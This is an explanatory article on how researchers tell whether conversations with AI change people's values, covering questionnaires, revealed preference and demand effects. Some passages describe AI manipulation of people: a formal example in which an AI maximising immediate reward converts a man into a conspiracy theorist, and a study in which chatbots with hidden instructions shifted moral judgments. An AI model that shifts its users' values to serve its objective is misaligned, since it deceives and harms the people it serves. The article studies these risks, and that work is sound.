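# Self-reports and behaviour as evidence that an AI changed what people value

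## Values, attitudes and conduct: what is being measured

Researchers use two kinds of evidence to judge whether an AI has changed what people value. A self-report is what people say about themselves, including what they say they did or will do. A behavioural measure is a record of something people did, such as signing, paying, voting or buying. Either can change after a conversation with an AI even if the person's values do not. The tools for distinguishing a change in values from a change in the measure alone come mostly from survey methodology and from the psychology and economics of attitudes. AI experiments from 2025 and 2026 are the newest source.

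Suppose Dana rates her concern for farm animals at 4 on a seven-point scale. She then talks with an AI for ten minutes about how farms keep hens, rates her concern at 5, and signs a petition against cages. She may now care more about animals. But she may also have learned how little room a caged hen has, or signed because nobody had ever shown her such a petition, or guessed what the researchers hoped to see. We can't tell which of these happened from her ratings and signature alone.

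### Beliefs, attitudes, values and preferences

A belief is what a person takes to be true, for instance that a caged hen cannot spread its wings. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as a ban on cages. A value is a lasting goal or standard that a person weighs against others across many situations. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, draws the line between the last two by their reach: attitudes usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations, and values transcend them. (Schwartz, a psychologist, also classes values as beliefs, but means convictions about what is desirable, not about what is the case.)

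Schwartz also holds that people rank their values by importance, and that the trade-off among competing values guides what they do. A change in Dana's values would therefore show when animal welfare conflicts with something else she cares about, such as cheap food or a family recipe. It should also show beyond hens, in what she thinks of leather or animal testing. According to Schwartz, people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when an action would serve one value and damage another. If so, people answering a questionnaire about their values are reporting on something they do not often examine.

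Attitudes are harder to separate from beliefs. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, reports the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of an attitude as an organised cluster of convictions about one object, some factual and some evaluative. On this definition, Dana can turn against cages because one of her factual convictions about them changed, even though animals matter to her as much as before.

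A preference is a ranking of options. The philosopher Daniel Hausman understands this ranking as reflecting everything the person considers relevant. Dana's preference for free-range eggs over cheaper ones therefore depends on several of her values and on her beliefs about the farms.

### Why an AI's influence on values matters

A principal is a person or group whose values an AI is meant to serve. An AI with several principals needs to aim at some compromise among their values, and designers who want it to keep up with those people will update this target when their values change. The AI's own conversations then help determine its target. Suppose ten principals rate the importance of animal welfare from 0 to 10, and the AI aims at the mean, which is 4. It talks with three of them, and each of the three goes from 3 to 6. The mean is now 4.9, and an AI that acts on it is faithfully serving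 its principals' current values, which it helped to change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. Standard methods train an AI against one fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they suit a person. In the paper's model, the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state", which the AI's actions can alter. In one example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would initially score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so converting him is the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps.

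Freezing the target at Bob's starting values does not solve the problem. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI with a frozen target would keep him one and draw him back if he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards influence people would not want or is so cautious that the AI may do nothing in many settings.

Their definition of influence matters for experiments. An AI influences a person, in this model, if the person's states over time follow a different distribution from the one they would have followed had the AI done nothing:

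P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

Here θ is the cognitive state at each of H steps, π is the AI's policy, and π_noop is the policy of inaction. Because the cognitive state covers preferences, beliefs and emotions together, the definition doesn't isolate changes in values. An AI that teaches Bob a true fact counts as influencing him just as much as one that alters what he cares about. The two cases call for different responses from a designer, because correcting a belief changes which actions serve Bob's values but not the values themselves.

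### What random assignment establishes

Nobody can observe Dana both with and without the conversation, so researchers randomly assign people to talk with the AI or do something else. In a large enough sample, the two groups, or arms, will be alike on average in everything that came before, from diet to politics. The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome that random assignment to a condition causes. The simplest estimate is the treatment arm's mean minus the control arm's mean. The control arm represents π_noop.

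Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their mean. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.4 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 66th percentile. But the same raw shift is larger in SDs when the group's answers varied less to begin with.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, ran an experiment of this kind with 200 US adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a real person's dilemma, wrote advice and completed a Schwartz questionnaire on value priorities. Only the second round differed between participants, who were randomly assigned either to discuss the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or to read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. The chatbots' instructions named no values and barred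 them from recommending a decision. Even so, participants who talked to a chatbot shifted from social goals towards personal ones by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points (0.37 to 0.51 SD) relative to the readers. By the third round, which involved no AI, the gap had shrunk to near zero.

With an average of fifty people per condition, these figures are rough, and the study could have missed a small lasting effect. Random assignment still gives good reason to think that the conversations caused the immediate shift, but it does not show what kind of shift occurred. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values active during a particular judgement from a person's lasting hierarchy of values, and they claim a change only in the active values.

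### Six explanations of a moved measure

If an experiment showed that conversations like Dana's raise both reported concern and the number of signatures, there would still be at least six possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened to Dana | Where it would tend to show |
|---|---|---|
| Demand effect | She fits her answer or action to what she thinks the researcher wants | In answers and signatures alike, as long as she connects them with the study |
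| Expressive or strategic answering | She uses the survey to take a side, or to sway whoever will act on the results | Mostly in answers, which cost nothing |
| Changed belief | She learned, or came to think, something about how hens live | In answers and actions that depend on that fact |
| Mobilisation | She already cared, and the conversation got her to act | In signatures more than in answers |
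| Passing shift of attention | Hens are on her mind for the moment | In both, for a short while |
| Changed value | She gives animal welfare more weight against her other goals | In both, across many situations and for a long time |

Several of these can be true of one person, and the treatment effect adds them together. The signature also doesn't rule out the first row, because Dana can sign to please a researcher as easily as she can tick a box. A behavioural measure reduces demand effects only if the act requires her to give something up or if she does not link it to the study.

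The distinction between the last two rows recurs in the psychology of value change. Steinert contrasts priming, which activates a concept without the person's knowledge and makes a value seem more important for the moment, with persuasion, which takes effort because it invites people to reconsider what they value. Animal rights activism is one of Steinert's examples of persuasion. A conversation about hens might prime or persuade, and a questionnaire straight afterwards would probably pick up both effects. Lasting change is possible. In experiments Steinert reports, people who had argued themselves into giving more weight to the welfare of those close to them still did so up to a month later.

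Strategic answering deserves more attention when an AI uses people's answers to set its target. A principal who knows that the AI aims at the mean of those answers has more reason to exaggerate than an ordinary survey respondent does.

### Which biases cancel

People shade their answers in all sorts of ways, and it is tempting to conclude that self-reports are worthless. For a randomised comparison that conclusion is too quick. Let V be the average concern people in an arm really have, and B the average amount by which their answers overstate it. The mean answer is V_T + B_T in the treatment arm and V_C + B_C in the control arm. Subtracting one from the other gives

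(V_T − V_C) + (B_T − B_C)

If the overstatement is the same in both arms, the second bracket is zero and only the real difference is left. For example, if everyone overstates concern for animals by 0.8 points because it sounds kind, and true concern averages 4.0 in the control arm and 4.3 in the treatment arm, the answers average 4.8 and 5.1. The difference between them is still the true 0.3.

The answers would again average 4.8 and 5.1 if the conversation changed nobody's concern but gave away the purpose of the study. Concern would be 4.0 in both arms, but people would overstate it by 0.8 points in the control arm and 1.1 in the treatment arm. Those two averages alone cannot distinguish this experiment from the previous one. A critic of such a study therefore has to explain why talking with the AI would change how much people flatter themselves in surveys, not just point out that they do.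 If the control group chats with the same AI about gardening, any wish to be polite to a chatbot affects both groups and cancels when they are compared. But only the treatment group gets the hint that the study is about animals, so the effect of that hint does not cancel.

The algebra holds only if bias adds a fixed amount. If overstatement pushes many people to the top of the scale, they have no room left to report a rise, and the estimated effect shrinks. If people report only half of any change in their concern, the estimate halves. Even a fixed bias, which cancels when one average is subtracted from another, remains in each average. An AI that takes the average answer of 4.8 as its principals' level of concern is wrong by 0.8 points, even if the experiment measured the change accurately.

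Changed beliefs, mobilisation and shifts of attention are real effects of the conversation, not errors in the answers, so a better control for politeness will not remove them.

### Choices as evidence, or as the thing itself

An alternative to asking people what they value is to watch what they do. This approach has a long history in economics, where it is called revealed preference. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid the field of quantities that nobody could observe. The paper separates two theses that people often confuse. The first, about evidence, is that economists should infer preferences from choices alone. The second, about what preferences are, is that saying Dana prefers free-range eggs to cheaper ones just means that she would choose them in certain circumstances.

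The case for the stronger thesis is that it leaves less room for error, because economists mostly have data on choices and could be wrong each time they infer a hidden mental state from one. Very different mental processes can also lead to the same purchases, so a theory of choice that takes no position on the process covers more people and doesn't depend on psychologists agreeing about it. A defender of this view would ignore Dana's 5 and look at a year of her grocery receipts.

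The rival view treats preferences as states of mind. The economist Amartya Sen questioned the revealed-preference approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), and Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that the preferences economists work with determine choices only together with beliefs. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. Grocery receipts have the same weakness as evidence. If Dana buys a carton marked "farm fresh" because she thinks the hens roam outdoors, the purchase reflects concern for hens, but only someone who knows how she understands the label can tell. If the shop stocks nothing better than caged eggs, her purchase reveals little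 about how much she cares about hens.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that the evidence for a theory can differ from what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to learn how people lived. Similarly, people's choices and statements can both be evidence of what they want.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, answers the argument from belief by describing the options as the chooser understands them. Sam chose what Sam took to be avocado cream, and the preference is still a pattern in choices. Beck reports the objection that this gives up the theory's original appeal, which was that theorists could work from choices alone without finding out what people believe. Beck also argues that if a preference is only a pattern of choosing, it cannot cause the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist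 defence of revealed preferences*, tries to answer this second objection with a different account of explanation.

Even if the reply is correct, a study of Dana has to measure her beliefs before it can count a signature as a sign of new values. On Thoma's account, news about cages changes the options Dana thinks she has, and her preference among the options, described that way, can stay the same. On Hausman's account, the news changes a belief, and the belief changes her choice.

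The mental-state view has an advantage when an AI acts for Dana, because the AI will face situations in which nobody has seen her choose. Beck describes a person who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings. An observer who sees only the ordinary days will record a preference for coffee and wrongly predict coffee before the next important meeting. A researcher who watches Dana sign a petition could make the same mistake, because her choice may depend partly on the researcher's presence.

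## Measuring values by questionnaire

Researchers can't see Dana's reasons by watching what she does, so they usually ask her questions as well. They can ask one question about cages, present several statements about farm animals, or give her an inventory of many things a person might care about.

A single item, such as "Should the law ban battery cages?", takes seconds and measures her attitude to one policy. Its weakness is random error. If Dana misreads a word or hesitates between 4 and 5, that slip affects her whole score. A multi-item attitude scale averages her answers to several statements, and slips in opposite directions tend to cancel. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If one measure has reliability r, the average of k equally good measures has reliability

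kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Rahman and colleagues ran a pilot with 100 people before their chatbot experiment. The reliability of one 19-item values form was between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the group of values. The reliability of three such forms combined was between 0.85 and 0.94, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

Adding items about hens makes the measure of Dana's attitude steadier, but it can't show what she would give up for them. A value inventory also covers her competing goals, so it can show whether one gained at the expense of another. But inventories are coarse. The one psychologists use most has a value for protecting the natural environment and several for the welfare of people, but none for animals. Dana could come to care much more about hens and her scores might barely change. A study of her conversation would therefore need an attitude scale to detect the change and an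 inventory to find out whether her broader values changed too.

### Portraits on a circle

That inventory is Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It consists of 57 one-sentence portraits, each describing a person of the respondent's gender. One example, from *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, is "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how similar each person is to them on six labelled points, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

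Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) explain the choices behind this format. Four of the six points express similarity and only two express dissimilarity, because people consider most values desirable and need finer distinctions at that end. The questionnaire, which never uses the word "values", asks respondents to compare the portrait with themselves rather than the reverse. This keeps their attention on the one goal in the sentence and away from other features of their self-image.

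An older survey by Schwartz asked people to rate abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth". Schwartz (2021) points out in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that this method assumes people have already put their values into words. With portraits, they need only recognise a value in a description of someone who holds it. Nine in ten respondents finish the portrait survey within eight minutes.

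Schwartz arranges nineteen values in a circle, and three portraits measure each one. A person can often pursue neighbouring values in a single action, while opposite values tend to conflict. Because the values blend into one another, researchers can divide the circle coarsely or finely. The usual coarse division has four higher-order values.

| Higher-order value | Shared goal | Narrower values |
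|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | The welfare of others and of nature | Caring, dependability, tolerance, concern for all people, nature |
| Conservation | Order, self-restraint and continuity | Tradition, following rules, not upsetting others, personal security, societal security |
| Self-enhancement | One's own success and influence | Achievement, power over people, power through resources |
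| Openness to change | Independence and novelty | Freedom of thought, freedom of action, stimulation |

Three more values lie on the borders: hedonism between openness and self-enhancement, face (one's public image) between self-enhancement and conservation, and humility between conservation and self-transcendence. Self-enhancement and openness have a personal focus, while conservation and self-transcendence have a social one.

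Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Across the groups, the nineteen values in Schwartz's theory fell in the order it predicts. The questionnaire measured fifteen of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most.

### Scoring against a person's own average

Someone who answers 5 to everything and someone who answers 3 to everything have the same priorities. Researchers remove such differences in how people use the scale by centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating across all the portraits from each of that person's value scores.

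Suppose Dana fills in a 19-item form, with one portrait per value, before and after discussing a promotion with an AI. Afterwards she rates each of the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher and changes nothing else. (Hedonism counts towards openness here, as it does in Rahman and colleagues' scoring.)

| | Items | Raw, before | Raw, after | Centred, before | Centred, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
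| Openness to change | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| Conservation | 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Self-transcendence | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | +1.00 | +0.84 |
| Face and humility | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | | |
| All portraits | 19 | 4.00 | 4.16 | | |

Dana's centred score for self-transcendence has fallen, although she says she cares about others exactly as much as before. Centred scores express relative importance, so when one rises, others have to fall. They also wouldn't show it if Dana came to care more about everything.

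Rahman and colleagues combine the four centred scores into a single measure of personal focus:

(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Dana's score rises from −0.93 to −0.50, a shift of +0.43 towards personal focus. Centring doesn't change this number, because it subtracts the same average from both halves of the formula.

### A shift that faded by the next task

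Rahman and colleagues found that people who talked with ChatGPT shifted by 0.43 on average, the same as Dana. The average shift was smaller for people who talked with Claude (0.38) or Gemini (0.31).

Each dilemma set personal against social interests. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job elsewhere and staying in a city with a partner who liked living there. The chatbot groups all began by asking what was worth weighing, and then typed freely. The control group read about 350 words restating considerations already present in the dilemma. The three rounds used different 19-item forms, so that nobody rated the same portrait twice. The effect is the chatbot group's change since the first round minus the readers' change over the same period:

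(chat₂ − chat₁) − (read₂ − read₁)

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the readers. Raw ratings of self-transcendence hardly changed. As in Dana's example, participants gave more weight to their own success but reported about as much concern for others as before.

By the third round, the gaps in personal focus between the chatbot groups and the readers had narrowed to between −0.06 and +0.08. About a third of the narrowing came from the readers, whose scores rose by 0.11, and the rest came from the chatbot groups, whose scores fell back.

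In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) distinguish value traits, which are a person's lasting priorities, from value states, which are the values active at one moment. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) explain that a state can look like a trait on a questionnaire because people who answer straight after an event rate the values it activated as more important than they otherwise would. Only two of the 25 value-change experiments they reviewed measured values again weeks or months later.

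The third round took about six minutes. A lasting hierarchy of values is unlikely to change and change back that quickly, so a temporary focus on certain values explains the results better than a change in the values themselves. However, the new dilemma may have hidden a small change in the hierarchy by drawing attention to other considerations.

Rahman and colleagues did not test for demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, or mention them among the study's limitations. Participants believed that the study concerned advice-giving and the assessment of AI, and learned its real purpose only at the end, so it seems unlikely that they thought the researchers wanted more self-enhancement. People who rated their chatbot more favourably also did not shift reliably further. The researchers do acknowledge that extra time to think may have caused part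 of the shift, because chatting took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading. They also acknowledge that they had no behavioural measure of the shift's consequences.

The written advice could have provided some evidence of those consequences. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but Rahman and colleagues did not score which side the advice favoured, so nobody knows whether the people who moved towards personal focus were also more likely to recommend taking the job.

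Even a brief shift matters if it coincides with a decision, or with an AI asking its principals what they value. Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile collected straight after a conversation may partly reflect that conversation. An AI that ends each chat with a values questionnaire could therefore pursue priorities that its principals drop within hours.

### Moral judgments two weeks later

A chatbot instructed to persuade may have longer-lasting effects. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After rating each scenario, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of these conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario, with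 hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. In the other four, it made small talk, for instance about cats and dogs. Participants rated each scenario again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenarios a third time 14 to 16 days later.

Among those 47, ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the chat and were 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 people had ratings that it tried to raise. Those ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the chat and were 4.67 two weeks later. Average ratings of the small-talk scenarios did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the chat, whether the chatbot had tried to lower or raise them.

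The largest effect size is 2.07 SD in the abstract and 2.27 SD in the main text, but dividing the rise from 3.19 to 4.67 by the spread of the initial ratings gives about 1.65. Even that figure is high partly because this group included only initial ratings below 5, which limits how much they can vary. The rise of about 1.5 points on a nine-point scale is easier to interpret.

The design also makes it hard to separate persuasion from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average the next time. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where regression would take the ratings anyway. The average for the small-talk scenarios can't reveal regression, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out, so Teng and colleagues split those scenarios by their starting rating. Immediately after the chats, only the ratings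 of the discussed scenarios had changed, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, ratings of the small-talk scenarios that had started high fell as well, while ratings of the discussed ones stayed roughly where they were. Some of the apparent two-week effect would therefore probably have occurred without persuasion.

It is also unclear whether the participants' values changed. They rated the same eight scenarios each time and were given no value inventory or new cases, so the experiment measured attitudes to particular acts. The researchers instructed the chatbot to bring up points such as pressure on the wrongdoer, missing information and whether the harm was reversible. A participant who comes to believe that the manager was under pressure may still disapprove of favouritism as much as before. A deeper change might also have affected ratings of deserved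 punishment, but after two weeks these showed no overall difference between discussed and small-talk scenarios. Teng and colleagues respond that punishment is a distinct kind of judgment and that their instructions did not target it.

The paper also concludes that participants were unaware of the influence, since they found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something without finding it more convincing than one that talks about cats.

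The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but their results are compatible. It may be that people keep associating arguments about a particular case with that case, while a general rise in the importance they place on success fades once they turn to something else.

### How much answers change by themselves

Test–retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* reports that earlier studies of Schwartz's values found averages of 0.64 and 0.65. If the true figure is 0.65 and the shortfall from 1 is all random error, the difference between a person's two scores will have an SD of √(2 × 0.35), or about 0.84 of the SD between people. Dana's score could easily change by that much even if nothing had happened to Dana. In the average change of fifty people, random error has an SD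 of only about 0.12, so an experiment can detect shifts in a group that are too small to identify in any one member.

Over years, real change and random error both lower the correlation between people's answers to repeated surveys. A Dutch panel study, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, found an average correlation of 0.53 between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, and of 0.44 over twelve years. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports correlations of about 0.50 between surveys in long-running German panels. If real change were the main reason the Dutch correlation between consecutive surveys was below 1, the correlation should have dropped much further over twelve years, so most of the instability from one survey to the next is probably random error.

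The way a questionnaire asks about values affects how much error it has. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) had people order ten of Schwartz's values twice within minutes. One group ranked the full list. Another saw five or six values at a time and picked the most and least important, a method called best–worst scaling. Average agreement between a person's two orderings was 0.47 for ranking and 0.69 for best–worst scaling, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed. Of the 45 possible pairs of values, people put about 33 in the same order both times when ranking and about 38 when using best–worst scaling. Middle ranks were the least stable. Best–worst scaling took nearly twice as long as ranking, 8.6 minutes against 4.6.

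### The effects of asking

A questionnaire can also change what it measures. In one of the priming experiments that Russo and colleagues describe, participants were primed by rating their agreement with four statements about self-enhancement or self-transcendence, which is in effect a very short values questionnaire. If rating four statements can bring a value to mind, answering a questionnaire with 57 portraits might do so too.

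A survey before the conversation may make people think about their values during it. Random assignment cancels this effect if it is the same in both arms, but not if thinking about values makes people more (or less) receptive to the AI. Researchers can test for this by giving the first survey to only a random half of each arm. Rahman and colleagues gave it to everyone, and they note that repeated questionnaires may have made people pay more attention to values. The steady rise in the readers' personal focus fits that concern, although the dilemmas or the AI-written text could also explain it.

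Participants may also come to read the same words differently. Liang and colleagues showed some people a different description of each value the second time, such as "helpful, honest, forgiving" in place of "benevolence". Their values presumably had not changed in those few minutes, but agreement between their two sets of best–worst choices was only 0.41, compared with 0.82 for people who saw the same wording twice.

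A conversation with an AI can change how a respondent interprets a questionnaire item, even if the wording stays the same. After hearing about caged hens, Dana might start to count farm animals as part of "nature" and rate the nature portrait higher, without caring about hens any more than before. Or she might hear about people who gave up their careers for animals, decide that "very much like me" demands more than she had thought, and lower her rating even as her concern grows. Comparing the arms doesn't remove these shifts, because only the treatment arm had the conversation.

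Schwartz and Cieciuch faced a similar problem when comparing cultures. They tested whether the same portraits belonged to the same values in every group and whether those values had the same meaning. Comparing group averages without bias also requires that people with equal values give equal answers, a stricter condition that Schwartz and Cieciuch did not expect their data to meet. With enough participants, researchers can run the same tests on the two arms of an experiment.

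A change in how people used the scale might explain part of Rahman and colleagues' result. In the chatbot groups, the average rating across all portraits rose by 0.07 to 0.26 points. If people became more willing to give high ratings, values that started low had the most room to rise. Liang and colleagues' participants on average rated power (a self-enhancement value) lowest and benevolence (a self-transcendence value) highest, so a general rise could lift self-enhancement more than self-transcendence. Centring would not correct for that difference, because it removes only a rise that is equal for all values.

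### What only asking can reach

Despite these problems, self-reports can reveal things that records of behaviour can't. Skimina and colleagues point out that the same act can serve opposite values. One person might work late to get ahead of colleagues (self-enhancement) and another to keep a promise to them (self-transcendence). Across many such people, the two motives could cancel out, so that both values appear unrelated to working late.

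Skimina and colleagues asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, to write down what they had been doing in the past fifteen minutes and to rate how important nine values were to them while they did it. The resulting 9,416 acts, each paired with the person's own ratings, include everyday activities that researchers would be unlikely to list in advance.

Some values are expressed in actions that a researcher can't easily record. Skimina and colleagues give two examples: doing one's best to understand a person with whom one strongly disagrees, which expresses tolerance, and playing down one's achievements, which expresses humility. An observer could easily miss the effort to understand, and could mistake playing down achievements for having none.

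## Demand effects: when participants answer as the researcher seems to want

Participants in an experiment can often guess what the researcher hopes to find. Demand effects arise when they fit their answers or actions to that guess.

The classic statement of the problem comes from the psychiatrist Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*. Orne asked some acquaintances for a favour and, once they had agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?", whereas people who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment typically responded to the same request with "Where?" In another trial, each participant received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on every sheet, and had to keep working until the experimenter came back. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Participants kept going for hours even when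 they had to tear up each sheet after finishing it. The groups contained only three or four people, so these trials prove little about people in general, but participants' explanations showed that they assumed the task had a purpose, such as testing their endurance.

Orne concluded that volunteers want a study to succeed and try to be a "good subject". They work out the study's purpose and respond in a way that supports the hypothesis. Orne called the cues they rely on demand characteristics. In Dana's case, the cues might include an advertisement for a study of "AI and animal welfare", a ten-minute conversation about hens and a question about hens straight afterwards.

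### Guessing, wanting and being able

A demand effect, in which Dana changes her answer to suit the researchers, can occur only if she has some idea of what they want, wishes to go along with it and is able to.

Dana's guess about what the researchers want can affect her answer even if it is wrong. Zizzo (2009) argues that demand effects are usually a problem only when they push in the direction that the study predicts. If Dana thinks the researchers hope to see people stand up to chatbots, she may report less change than she feels, and an effect that shows up anyway is more convincing. That is reassuring for researchers who want to demonstrate an effect, but less so for designers who want to check that their AI leaves its principals' values alone, because they need to avoid missing a real change.

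People who know what the researcher wants do not always provide it. Orne suspected that cues influence participants most when they convey the study's purpose without being obvious. Participants who fully understand what the experimenter expects may try so hard to be honest that they err in the opposite direction.

Participants' ability to answer as the researcher seems to want depends on the measure. Dana can easily tick 6 instead of 5 on a rating scale. She can't give more to a charity if she has already given everything she received for taking part, and wanting to please the researcher won't help her answer a quiz about the legal size of a cage.

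Participants can go along with the researchers without lying. Orne thought that people mostly play the good subject unconsciously. Dana might look for reasons to care about hens because the study seems to call for them, and find some that convince her. Her concern would then have risen, but partly because she was in a study. The same conversation at home might not have had that effect.

Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, but Orne warned that this often ends in a "pact of ignorance". Participants suspect that knowing too much would disqualify their answers, and researchers don't want to lose the data, so neither side presses the point. Even candid replies are hard to use. If the conversation has a larger effect on people who guessed the hypothesis, demand could explain that, but so could attention, because people who listen closely to a chatbot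 are more likely both to notice what it is arguing for and to be persuaded. If attention is the explanation, excluding everyone who guessed correctly would remove some of the people whose views really changed.

### Bounding the effect

Researchers can deliberately push participants toward an answer and measure how much their responses change, instead of trying to hide the hypothesis or find out who guessed it. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) formalizes this method.

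They call what a person would do with no wish to please the experimenter the natural action, a. Researchers observe aᴸ, which may differ from a because of hints in the study. The difference, aᴸ − a, is the latent demand effect. With 1 for the treatment arm and 0 for the control arm, and each symbol standing for an average,

aᴸ₁ − aᴸ₀ = (a₁ − a₀) + (aᴸ₁ − a₁) − (aᴸ₀ − a₀)

The first bracket is the effect researchers want to measure. The other two, like overstatement in self-reports, cancel only if they are equal in both arms. The paper gives an example where they are unequal. People decide how much of $10 to give to a stranger, and would naturally give $4 whether or not the stranger knows about the decision. But they infer that the experimenter hopes for generosity in one version of the task and selfishness in the other, so they give $5 in the first and nothing in the second, and the whole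 $5 difference is a demand effect.

To find out how large such effects could be, researchers randomly assign some participants in each arm to an instruction that signals a wish for higher responses, and others to one that signals a wish for lower responses. The average response is a⁺ in the first group and a⁻ in the second. The method relies on two assumptions.

- **Monotonicity:** a⁻ ≤ aᴸ ≤ a⁺. On average, people whom the researchers push upwards don't respond by going down, and the reverse.
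- **Bounding:** a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺. The natural action lies somewhere between the responses to the two instructions.

Researchers can check monotonicity by also including a group with no instruction. They can't check bounding directly, because nobody observes the natural action. If bounding holds in both arms, the true treatment effect lies in the interval

[a⁻₁ − a⁺₀, a⁺₁ − a⁻₀]

The lower end compares treated participants given the downward instruction with control participants given the upward one, the combination least favourable to the hypothesis. The upper end swaps the two instructions.

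Suppose everyone in Dana's study receives a $1 bonus and can give any share of it to a charity that campaigns against cages. With no special instruction, people who talked with the AI about hens give 0.42 of the bonus on average, and people who talked with it about gardening give 0.30, so the estimated effect is 0.12. The table shows two invented sets of results from the same study after the researchers add the instructions.

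| | Control, pushed down | Control, pushed up | Treated, pushed down | Treated, pushed up | Bounds on the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants respond a little | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Participants respond a lot | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.52 | −0.12 to 0.32 |

In the first case, the lower bound is 0.38 − 0.34 = 0.04, so the conversation raised donations even on the least favourable assumption about demand. In the second case, the lower bound is 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, so demand could account for the whole effect, though it may still be real.

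Random error makes both intervals wider. In the paper's giving task, the share that people gave had an SD of about 0.26. If the spread were the same in Dana's study, each of the four groups would need about 340 people for a lower bound of 0.04 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

Researchers willing to assume more can get a single estimate by pushing both arms in the same direction. If everyone is fully convinced that the researchers want high donations, the hints in the conversation about hens no longer affect what participants think the researchers want. In the second row of the table, the difference between the arms is 0.52 − 0.42 = 0.10 under the upward instruction and 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 under the downward one. This comparison also requires both arms to respond equally strongly to the same belief. Researchers can check this requirement, and it holds here, since each arm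 gives 0.22 more under the upward instruction than under the downward one.

The choice of instruction involves a trade-off. If it is too strong, the bounds become too wide to be useful. If it is too weak, they may miss the natural action altogether. In the paper's model, a participant's belief about what the researchers want runs from −1 (certainly low responses) to +1 (certainly high ones). Let p_L be the probability that the participant gives to the study's own hints being genuine information and not noise, and p_T the same for the instruction. If the hints point up and the instruction points down, the belief becomes

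(p_L − p_T) / (1 − p_L p_T)

With faint hints (p_L = 0.3) and a moderately credible instruction (p_T = 0.6), Dana's belief is about −0.37. She thinks the researchers probably want a small donation, so her response falls below her natural one, as the method requires. With obvious hints (p_L = 0.8), the same instruction leaves her belief at about +0.38. She still thinks the researchers want her to give, so her donation stays above her natural one and is not a lower bound. For the method to work, the instruction has to be at least as informative as the hints it opposes.

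### How far people move

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tested how people respond in seven online experiments, with about 19,000 participants and eleven standard economics tasks. The tasks included giving money away, investing, reporting coin flips honestly and pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. The weak instruction stated an expectation, for instance that people who saw these instructions would invest more than they normally would. The strong one asked for help and began "You will do us a favor if you".

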